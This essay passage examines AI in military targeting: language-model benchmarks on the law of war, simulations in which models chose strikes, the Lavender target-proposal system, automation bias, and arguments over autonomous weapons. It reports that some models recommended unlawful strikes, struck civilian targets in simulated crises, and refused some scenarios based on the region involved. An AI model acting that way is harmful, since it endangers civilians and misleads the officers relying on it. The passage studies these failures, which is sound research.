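Danaher's suggestion that machines could learn judgement from examples was largely speculative in 2015. Large language models now make it possible to test. They learn from large amounts of text without anyone writing a complete code of conduct for war, and they can answer questions about cases described in ordinary words. The test is imperfect because the text also includes treaties and legal commentary, and developers train the models to follow some written principles.

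The 136 scenarios in *WARBENCH* come from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. In January and February 2026 the researchers asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each. The legal problems included human shields, cultural sites, and military targets next to protected buildings. Three language models marked the answers by majority vote, using checklists written by three experts in military law.

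| Model | Refused to answer | Mentioned the legal constraint | Complied with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35% |
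| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31% |

The best models did much better than the argument about codifying morality would suggest. They still broke the law too often to be trusted with such decisions, but stronger models have appeared since. The three models that did the marking were also among the nine tested, which might have favoured them, although the checklists left them little discretion.

The three small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas with no mention that these were protected. The leading commercial models mostly made subtler errors, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several competing aims. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, making up 38% of the total.

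Small models matter because a drone without a radio link would have to carry its model on board. Engineers can make a model fit on modest hardware by storing its numbers less precisely. When the researchers did this to the three small models, compliance fell from 31–38.5% to 7.5–14.5%. The compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to decide, well over the researchers' tactical limit of five seconds. However, the researchers report that the models capable of explicit reasoning committed fewer inadvertent violations when they used it.

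### Refusing an order and choosing a target

An easier test is to ask a model for something plainly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 98%.

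Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* instead let models choose. In each simulation, six imaginary countries went through a 14-turn crisis, with the same model playing all six. Each turn, every country could take three actions from a list of 30. Half were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

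LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. Strikes on dual-use targets were far more common, averaging between 14.8 and 17.4 per simulation, with no significant difference between the models. Many such strikes can be lawful, but each would need a proportionality assessment.

GPT-4o refused nearly every unlawful request in one experiment but attacked civilians in a third of its simulated wars in the other. These results are compatible because each simulation involved up to 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 civilian strikes per simulation, about 0.6% of that maximum, whereas picking actions at random would have produced 42. The model was clearly avoiding civilian targets, but not consistently enough. A system with a 99% success rate per decision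 can still fail several times over hundreds of decisions.

The models also chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The models' strikes averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. A longer war doesn't make a hospital a lawful target, so the turn number shouldn't have made this much difference.

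The experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better, because real officers didn't play the same game. Offering so many strikes may also have encouraged violence. More recently, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, tested models on realistic scenarios in a neighbouring field, human rights law. Overall accuracy was between 34% and 58%, but scores on individual reasoning tasks ranged from 2.5% to 77%, which suggests that performance still varies greatly with the task.

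### What a correct answer shows

A high score could mean that a model reliably gives the right verdict, that it responds to the facts that make the verdict right, or that it understands why those facts matter. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and the tests support them to different degrees.

Even reliability is hard to measure where experts disagree. *WARBENCH* turned proportionality into a checklist based on past cases. But officers disagree widely about acceptable harm, so other experts might have accepted some of the answers it counted as violations. The checklist is also an attempt to codify proportionality, which Purves and colleagues say can't be done. If they are right, the benchmark will sometimes mark a sound judgement as wrong.

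We can test whether a model responds to the right facts by changing one fact in a scenario. The answer may need to change if the clinic beside the tank is empty, but it shouldn't change just because the war is in a different part of the world. Results so far are mixed. In Drinkall's simulations, the region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes, but Gemini-2.5 chose about 80% more dual-use strikes when the crisis was set in the Middle East than when an otherwise identical crisis was set in the South China Sea. In *WARBENCH*, all the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, which were just as violent. The models had presumably recognised the conflicts even though the names were missing.

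In the *WARBENCH* table, every model complied with the law more often than it mentioned the relevant constraint. If the two columns count the same constraints, the models made some lawful recommendations without mentioning what made the alternative unlawful. They may have accounted for it without saying so. Or the lawful option may have been the better tactic, in which case a small change to the scenario could have produced an unlawful answer.

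Understanding is harder still to test. A model that explained why the patients matter, and applied the explanation correctly to unfamiliar cases, would have much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding a rule. Purves and colleagues would also require the patients' lives to be the model's own reason for holding fire. No test of verdicts could establish that, because the sociopathic soldier would pass every one, and he could probably write a good essay on why civilians deserve protection. Madock points out that a machine with moral reasons of its own would deserve the same consideration as a human soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would lose much of its point.

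It matters more to the patients whether the weapon will spare them in a situation that nobody tested. A soldier's motives make a practical difference here, because someone who cares about the patients will look for them even if the order doesn't mention a clinic, while someone who only follows the order may not. A machine could look for them without caring about them, but its makers would have to show that it does so in places and circumstances unlike those it was trained on.

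## Lavender: software that proposes targets for people to strike

In the cases so far, people have decided what a weapon may attack, and the weapon has found and struck it. Some armies also use the reverse arrangement, in which software called a decision-support system proposes whom or what to attack, and people approve the proposals and carry out the strikes. Like the F-16 pilot, the person in the loop may decide very little. The most disputed of these systems is Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza.

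### What intelligence officers told +972 Magazine

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) appeared in April, six months after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with software that proposes targets during the war.

The officers said the army had previously allowed planned strikes on people in their homes only when the targets were senior commanders, and that staff had gathered evidence on each one individually. After the attack, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. There were tens of thousands of them, and the army hadn't kept track of the junior ones. Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, looked for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the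 score at which a person became a potential target.

The main figures they gave were:

- **People marked.** Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number rose and fell with the threshold.
- **Errors.** About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.
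- **Time per check.** One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, to make sure that the target was male. The military wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.
- **Civilian deaths.** In the first weeks, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant (the sources differ). For some senior commanders it accepted more than 100.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home. The officers said that the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to find there, and that it used unguided bombs on junior militants to save more expensive ones.

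The 10% error rate is the share of marked people who turned out not to be affiliated with Hamas, so it already reflects how rare militants are in the population. If it held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But the rate came from a sample taken at one time, and one officer said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets, which would probably have produced more errors. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also looser than "lawful target". A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

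### What the army denies and what others have found

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using artificial intelligence to predict whether someone is a terrorist. A longer statement (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, describes a very different procedure from the one in the article.

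| Decision | According to +972 Magazine's sources | According to the IDF |
|---|---|---|
| The target class | All members of Hamas's military wing | Members of organised armed groups, and people taking a direct part in hostilities |
| The particular target | Lavender's score, then a check that the person is male | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorised officer approves the result |
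| The weapon | Unguided bombs for junior militants | A munition chosen for each target, in most cases a guided one |
| The acceptable harm | A fixed limit for all junior militants | A separate assessment for each strike |
| The approval | Often a "rubber stamp" | An operational commander decides, after considering legal and humanitarian factors |

The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in particular weeks, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. But the IDF's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on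 the same technology. The organization also confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not document when or where the army had used any of these systems.

In December 2024, The Washington Post published an investigation based on more than a dozen interviews. Three people confirmed that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants. Two said the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human analysis to support Lavender's prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Vetting a proposal from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings, took from three minutes to five hours. One soldier said that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

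Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds are probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Their source appears to be the Post's investigation, which describes longer checks but also cases with hardly any checking.

There is therefore good evidence that the army had software that rated people as likely militants, and two investigations found that checks became weaker early in the war. The figures of 37,000 people, 10% errors and 20 seconds come from +972 Magazine's sources. The casualty limit has more support because the Post reports a figure of about 15 civilians per low-level militant, based on soldiers' testimonies to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can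 fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

### When a proposal amounts to a decision

A proposal amounts to a decision to the extent that a reviewer would approve a wrong one as readily as a right one. Suppose someone secretly replaced one name on Lavender's list with that of a man picked at random. Under the procedure the IDF describes, an analyst would look for evidence against him, find none and remove him. Under the procedure the officers describe, the reviewer would hear a male voice and approve the strike. The man would then die because his name was on the list, even though a person had approved the strike.

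By this standard, the male-voice check added very little. If Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those were women, the check would remove the 20 women. Eighty of the remaining 980 people, or about 8%, would still be on the list by mistake.

The class of people Lavender was meant to recognise has far less clear boundaries than the class of tanks a drone recognises. One of the officers asked whether it includes former members of Hamas, or people who help Hamas without pay. This weakens a reply Leveringhaus could make, that Lavender only recognised members of a class that commanders had already approved. If nobody settles such questions explicitly, the training examples and the threshold determine who is included, so the software generates part of the targeting decision. The officers said they had to treat its output almost as an order, which put them in the position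 Leveringhaus gave to machines in 2013.

One senior officer defended the arrangement, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". Arkin made a similar argument for robots. But Lavender only determined who counted as a militant. Humans chose how many of a militant's neighbours and relatives could die with him, and several of the officers described a vengeful mood in the army at the time.

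That choice probably mattered more than Lavender's errors. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army had struck 1,000 such houses and misidentified the man in 100 of them. If Lavender had made no errors, those 100 men and the 1,000 civilians with them would have been spared. The other 9,000 civilians would still have died, because the army had decided to bomb junior militants at home and to accept that many civilian deaths per strike.

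### What a reviewer has to know and be able to do

An officer who approves a name on a list makes a judgement of their own only if they could have reached a different one for good reasons. That takes knowledge of several things:

- why the software marked this person, including the evidence behind the score
- how often it is wrong at the current threshold, and in what way (one officer said that most mistakes came from militants giving their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger)
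- something about the person that doesn't come from the software
- what makes someone a lawful target, since changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a militant doesn't

The reviewer also needs enough time, permission to ask for more intelligence, and the authority to say no. Rejecting a name shouldn't require more justification than approving it, because the law presumes a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

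These conditions can fail at different levels of command. According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. The commanders had the authority to refuse a strike but no reason to question a particular name.

The army's lack of time to check targets was partly its own choice, because it could have struck fewer people per day. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 300 reviewers about 15 working days of eight hours. In practice it would have taken longer, because the soldiers also had buildings to check and not all of them were analysts. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and finding out who was carrying a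 phone was surely feasible in some of these cases.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and information may defer to the software. This tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves is called automation bias. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

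Some of the older evidence comes from pilots. French's *War and Technology* quotes a summary of two experiments by the researcher M. L. Cummings. In one, commercial pilots used a flight-planning tool that sometimes gave bad advice. When the situation was uncertain, 40% reasoned less or not at all and deferred to the tool, although they had the means to explore alternatives. In the other, pilots replanned a military flight with an automated aid. They could always have significantly improved the route it suggested, but tended to accept it without question.

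*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions about killing in a simulated drone war. The first experiment had 135 participants, who each completed 12 trials. In every trial they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

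When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. They also reversed the decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of these cases.

This is strong evidence that people can give way to worthless advice, but the participants had little chance to discover that it was worthless, because nobody told them which answers were right. They were also only 55% confident in their first answers on average, and someone that unsure might sensibly defer to a machine they believe to be competent. Reviewers of target lists may be in a similar position if they rarely learn whether the people they approved as targets were militants.

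Kahn and colleagues compared future army officers with civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, identified military targets in an online survey, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries, drawn from the survey of the general public in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). That survey also varied how confident the adviser was and how much testing or training it had undergone. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

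The result is encouraging, and the cadets' training may explain it, though the researchers can't prove this. But only 44.6% of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and none was reviewing dozens of names a day under pressure to produce more targets. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An Israeli officer similarly said that checks shrank to a few seconds because Lavender was usually right.

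### Two views of the same situation

In 1992 in Somalia, an American tank commander, Colonel Michael Campbell, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks near a village. The tanks' turrets turned towards his troops, who asked urgently for permission to fire. He hesitated and refused. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. They had found the tanks abandoned and were playing in them. French, who tells the story, asks how much harder it would have been to refuse if a targeting system had also correctly identified the vehicles as tanks and marked them as urgent targets.

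De Greef and Leveringhaus use the term *moral perception* for knowledge of the morally relevant facts in a situation, such as the presence of the children. They connect it with the Nuremberg trials, after which soldiers who excused a crime by pointing to orders also had to show that the orders had seemed legitimate on the information available. But technology increasingly determines what information is available. It may filter out an important fact, or supply so much data that the operator overlooks it. If operators can then plausibly say that the system kept them from knowing, it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible. De Greef and Leveringhaus conclude that engineers have a moral obligation to design for responsibility.

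They propose a partnership in which the person and the machine assess the situation separately. The machine always forms its own view, even of an object the operator is already handling, and stores it apart from the operator's. The system then compares the two views and the arguments for each, so that a disagreement can alert the operator to something they missed. A "working agreement" sets out beforehand who does what. On a warship, for example, the machine might identify the radar contacts that are easy to classify and leave the ambiguous ones to the officer.

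Eight navy officers tried this arrangement. They liked the division of labour, especially under time pressure, and were relieved that they could concentrate on the harder tasks. Some disagreed with the machine's interpretation but said they understood and respected it. The officers' approval doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes or noticed more of the facts that matter morally.

Holbrook and colleagues' participants also made their own assessment before hearing the robot's, and still gave way in most disagreements. Separate assessments therefore need a rule for what happens when they differ. If the rule had been to hold fire, even that robot would have prevented some mistakes. If participants were right 72% of the time about both enemies and civilians, they would have struck 28% of the civilian sites by following their own first answers. Firing only when the robot also said "enemy" would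 have halved this to 14%, but also halved the share of enemy sites struck, from 72% to 36%. A competent machine would offer a much better trade-off, unless it made the same mistakes as the person, as it might if both relied on the same phone records.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support compared

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two technologies. Much like Leveringhaus, Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as executing targeting decisions. Decision-support systems can help people make particular decisions throughout the targeting process, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage afterwards.

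An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts it and acts on it. The main legal worry with an autonomous weapon is whether the user's assessment will still be valid when it strikes, whereas with decision support it is how far a person may rely on the software when making that assessment. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but it is less clear whether this covers software that only advises.

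Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction can disappear in practice. A Patriot battery, for example, can fall into either category, depending on which mode its crew uses. Likewise, if people under time pressure passively approve whatever a decision-support system recommends, it effectively becomes an autonomous weapon. They seem right that human judgement is lost, but such a system may decide more than most autonomous weapons do. A Harpy finds radars that people have classed as hostile, while Lavender, as the officers describe it, worked out who belonged to the enemy.

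Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider separate international talks on decision-support systems. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on legal reviews, goes further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, calling on states to stop basing target recommendations on such systems until there are rules for them. The group says these rules should prevent the software from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse to have their personal data used in this way, and require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results.

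The rule about the primary basis addresses the central problem, and the army's procedures already forbid relying on Lavender or the Gospel alone. The rule would need an outside check, because the dispute over Lavender is largely about whether officers followed those procedures. A right to refuse seems harder to apply when the data come from an enemy's surveillance. A complete halt would also stop uses that may protect civilians, such as software that warns an analyst about people near a target. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons might not address any of this, since people approve and carry out the strikes.

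### Iran and the arrival of language models

Decision support has spread since the first months of the Gaza war. The American system Maven helps identify targets by combining image recognition, machine learning and data from many sources. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, a 20-person American unit using Maven had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*, the head of an Israeli military software unit said that another system, LOCHEM, helped set priorities and plan strikes on Iran.

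Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Responsible Statecraft opinion article *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that humans can't verify that many in a day, but the number alone doesn't show this. Even at five hours per target, 625 people could check 1,000 in an eight-hour shift, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The speed is a reason to ask how many people checked each target and what they looked at.

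Much less is known about the military use of language models. Blanchard and Bruun mention reports that armed forces have developed and adopted them to help plan attacks, and describe an American company that advertised a chatbot for choosing a munition to destroy a given target. The chatbot was supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. The advertisement doesn't show that anyone has relied on the product in combat. A language model could make automation bias worse, because it can justify a bad proposal as fluently as a good one. Tests have also found that models sometimes recommend unlawful strikes.

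Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the US government would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A ban on use in autonomous weapons would not alone stop anyone from using a model to list targets for officers to approve.

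### The moment of firing

Lavender is more troubling than a Phalanx gun far out at sea if the worry is that people die without anyone first judging that they may be killed. The Phalanx fires without anyone pressing a button, but its crew has decided what it may shoot at and can see that the sea around it is empty. In the officers' account of Lavender, people approved every strike, but for many of the dead, nobody had checked whether they were militants.

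A rule that a human must always fire the weapon would have changed nothing in that account. The army had already widened the target class, trained the software on loosely chosen examples, lowered the threshold, fixed the number of acceptable deaths and dropped most of the checks. People made these choices days or weeks before the strikes, and the choices affected thousands of households at once. Concentrating on the moment of firing therefore does overlook much of the moral problem.

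Some facts can't be known until just before a strike, so a check at that point still matters. +972 Magazine's sources said that bombs sometimes destroyed a family's home at night when the marked man wasn't there, because no officer had checked in real time. Better training data and a stricter threshold would not have saved those families, but a final check just before the strike might have.

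## The soldier who holds fire: what is wrong with a weapon that only executes

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who had jumped out of a trench and was running along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. But he also didn't feel like it, because he had come to Spain to shoot fascists, and a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature.

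At Anzio, in the Second World War, some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed they could shoot him. They debated whether to kill him and scared him away instead. Their sergeant thought this was a mistake, because the man would tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

Michael Walzer discusses both incidents in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Neither man was wounded or surrendering, so the law allowed their enemies to kill them. Walzer doesn't claim that anyone had a duty to spare them. But he thinks the refusals to shoot show something fundamental about the rules of war, because recognising someone's right to life means seeing that person as equal in value to oneself.

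Suppose the tank-hunting drone finds an enemy tank in an empty field, with its crew sunbathing on the hull. There are no civilians nearby, nobody is surrendering, and the commander's order plainly covers the tank. The drone fires and kills the crew. It has carried out a lawful human decision without error, so nobody can object that the machine misapplied distinction or proportionality.

### The argument from human agency

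Leveringhaus thinks that something is still missing, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. Killing an enemy combatant can be permissible without being desirable.
2. A soldier with orders to kill can still decline at the last moment, perhaps out of pity.
3. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has picked out a target that fits its program.
4. Replacing the soldier with the weapon therefore removes the last chance to revise the decision to kill.
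5. This is a loss, so anyone who wants to replace the soldier needs a strong justification.

Leveringhaus calls this the argument from human agency. It applies even if the machine decides nothing. If anything, it is clearest when the machine only executes, because such a machine cannot reconsider.

Leveringhaus raises three challenges to the argument. One is that combatants have no right to be spared, so nobody owes it to the sunbathing crew to hold fire. Leveringhaus accepts this but replies that morality involves more than rights, and that it can be better not to kill enemy soldiers even if killing them would wrong nobody. Orwell's case supports this. Few people would say he had to let the man go, but most would probably think a little better of him for it.

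Another objection is that older weapons already leave little room for mercy. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. Leveringhaus answers that a bomber pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, whereas an autonomous weapon needs no further decision after launch. Leveringhaus concludes that many accepted weapons are more objectionable than people assume if their human supervisors have almost no real chance to stop an attack.

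A pilot who presses a button above the clouds, however, doesn't have the choice Orwell had. The pilot can refuse the mission but can't see a man holding up his trousers and decide to spare him. The commander can likewise refuse to launch the drone, but after the launch nobody can see the crew and then hold fire.

| Weapon | Who can refuse last | What they can know about the victims |
|---|---|---|
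| Rifle | The soldier, before pulling the trigger | What they look like and what they are doing |
| Mortar | The crew, before each shell | Often only that enemy soldiers are in the area |
| Cruise missile | The launch crew, or whoever can redirect it in flight | What the planners knew about the place |
| Tank-hunting drone | The commander at launch, or whoever can recall it | The kind of target and the area |
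| Landmine | The soldier who lays it | Almost nothing, and a victim may not have been born yet |

The argument from human agency therefore applies to older weapons too. It counts against a landmine even more than against the drone, and nearly as much against a cruise missile. An army gives up very little mercy when the drone replaces a cruise missile, but more when it replaces a tank crew who could have seen the enemy sunbathing.

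The last challenge is that saved lives may outweigh the loss, since sparing a combatant isn't a duty. Leveringhaus agrees that they may. An objection based on dignity would normally rule out such a trade-off, but the argument from human agency only requires that the humanitarian gains be high and that defenders of autonomous weapons demonstrate them.

### A law that permits killing but never requires it

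In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) see a similar problem with autonomous weapons, even though they assume these weapons could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so soldiers and commanders are always free to use less force than it allows. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom central to the law's humanitarian purpose. They fear that autonomous weapons could use all the force the law permits against every lawful target, all the time.

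This fear fits a weapon ordered to attack any lawful target much better than it fits the tank-hunting drone, because the drone's commander has already excluded enemy infantry, supply lorries and all tanks outside the area. The commander could also have excluded retreating tanks. People can therefore write a good deal of restraint into an order, but not the restraint a soldier shows on seeing something nobody expected.

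Shany and Shereshevsky use Walzer's stories but rest their case on the soldier's choice itself rather than on compassion, partly because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. A soldier might hold fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim, and as long as that is possible, neither the soldier nor the enemy has to regard the outcome as fixed. They connect this with human dignity, which they think includes the belief that people can shape their own lives.

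The value of holding fire probably doesn't lie in the outcome being open. If a drone spared one tank in twenty at random, every enemy crew would have some reason to hope, and nobody could say in advance who would die. Yet hardly anyone would think this randomness restored what was valuable in Orwell's decision. Shany and Shereshevsky could fairly reply that a random result is not a choice. But then the value seems to lie in one person recognising another, which leads back to something like Leveringhaus's appeal to pity.

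They acknowledge that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced harm and suffering, this could override their argument. They also acknowledge that the argument would be weaker against a weapon designed to hold back as people sometimes do, although they see few signs that states plan to build one.

They also think their objection doesn't apply to decision-support systems, because a person who defers to software has chosen to do so and could still refuse. Applied to Lavender, this reasoning oddly implies that an officer who spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male would have preserved human agency, while a commander who spent a day planning an attack on tanks would not. The power to refuse does little to protect the person on the list if the reviewer has learned nothing about them.

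It is uncertain whether any of this is already binding law. Shany and Shereshevsky look for support in the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that refers to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" for cases that treaties do not cover. They find stronger support in human rights law, especially the right to life, but acknowledge that states may not accept the argument.

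### Heller's case for counting the dead

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps anger under control. Real soldiers are often tired, frightened and biased, and Heller cites decades of psychological research on how badly people judge under such conditions. Like Leveringhaus, he thinks autonomous weapons only execute rules people have programmed into them.

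He has several replies to the appeal to compassion:

- It rarely comes up in modern war, because so much of the killing is done by people who can't see their victims' faces, such as a crew firing rockets at a target 50 miles away.
- Compassion doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.
- People who can feel pity can also feel hatred. One monitoring project listed 20 conflict locations where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.
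- Mercy can cost lives. Heller has some sympathy with the sergeant at Anzio, since the German might have gone on to kill prisoners or civilians. If enough soldiers spared their enemies, their side would lose, which would be a bad outcome if it was defending itself against aggression.

The point about distance is good and matches the table above. The estimate about misidentification shows that better recognition could save many civilians, but not that machines would provide it.

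Heller also infers from figures on the Vietnam War that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. But those figures count how many soldiers shot at the enemy. Firing back in a battle is very different from shooting a man who is holding up his trousers, so the figures are weak evidence about how often soldiers show mercy when they have the chance.

Heller concludes that autonomous weapons should be judged by their results, and he finds it hard to justify rejecting them if they would cause fewer civilian deaths and less unnecessary suffering among combatants. He measures results mainly by compliance with the law, however, which leaves out the men in Walzer's stories, because killing them would have been lawful. A weapon can break the law less often and still kill more people. Suppose that soldiers in some battle would mistakenly kill five civilians and spare four harmless-looking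 enemies, while a machine would mistakenly kill two civilians and spare nobody. The machine would make three fewer mistakes, but one more person would die. Many people would still choose the machine because it protects civilians.

### The exchange of 2025

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, deny that critics idealise soldiers. They argue that flawed people made the law of war for other flawed people, and that machines don't fit it because they can't understand what it means to kill someone. They accuse Heller of idealising the machine instead. One of his accuracy figures, 94.78%, came from a company whose software classifies photographs of consumer products. Another came from a promotional video for a system that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

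Schwarz and Renic also doubt that programming a weapon in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller points out that soldiers sometimes fire at a suspected enemy position just to make anyone hiding there reveal themselves. Schwarz and Renic reply that these soldiers don't know whom they might hit, but they do understand what killing is. The commander who launches the tank-hunting drone understands this too. The difference is that the commander decides hours earlier and without seeing the crew.

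Heller's *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* quotes a reply from the legal scholar Marta Bo, who thinks comparing soldiers with machines is problematic. She argues that there are no clear benchmarks for how often soldiers make targeting mistakes, and that an accuracy rate measured on one sample of data may not hold in a new war. She also points out that most armies intend to combine people and machines, so it matters more how the two will work together.

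Heller concedes that companies exaggerate and that nobody knows how far the technology will improve. But he claims only that a state may use an autonomous weapon where it would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and the state has to show this. He thinks machines may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. Testing soldiers is also difficult, because no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death. If the weapons can't pass, Heller says he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He considers it an open empirical question whether combining soldiers with software would help them choose targets or distort their choices.

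This makes Heller's position much easier to accept, but weaker as a defence of any existing weapon. It also brings him fairly close to Leveringhaus, whom he presents as opposing even a technologically perfect killer robot. In the 2022 chapter, however, Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could justify replacing soldiers. Heller would permit the weapon once it matched soldiers, while Leveringhaus would require it to do considerably better. If mercy has any value, matching soldiers isn't quite enough unless some other benefit makes up the difference, such as saving the lives of soldiers who no longer have to fight.

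### Who answers for an accident

Sparrow's responsibility gap concerns harm that nobody intended or foresaw. Suppose the drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank because of a fault that no test had revealed, and it kills the farmer. A court can convict someone of a war crime only if that person acted with intent or knowledge or, under some rules, recklessly. In this case it might have nobody to convict.

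Heller replies that older weapons and human soldiers leave the same gap. A reliable cruise missile may malfunction, an unexpected wind may carry bombs into a village, or a soldier may honestly mistake an ambulance for a tank. None of these is a war crime if the people involved had no idea it might happen. Critics would therefore have to show that autonomous weapons cause more such accidents than soldiers do.

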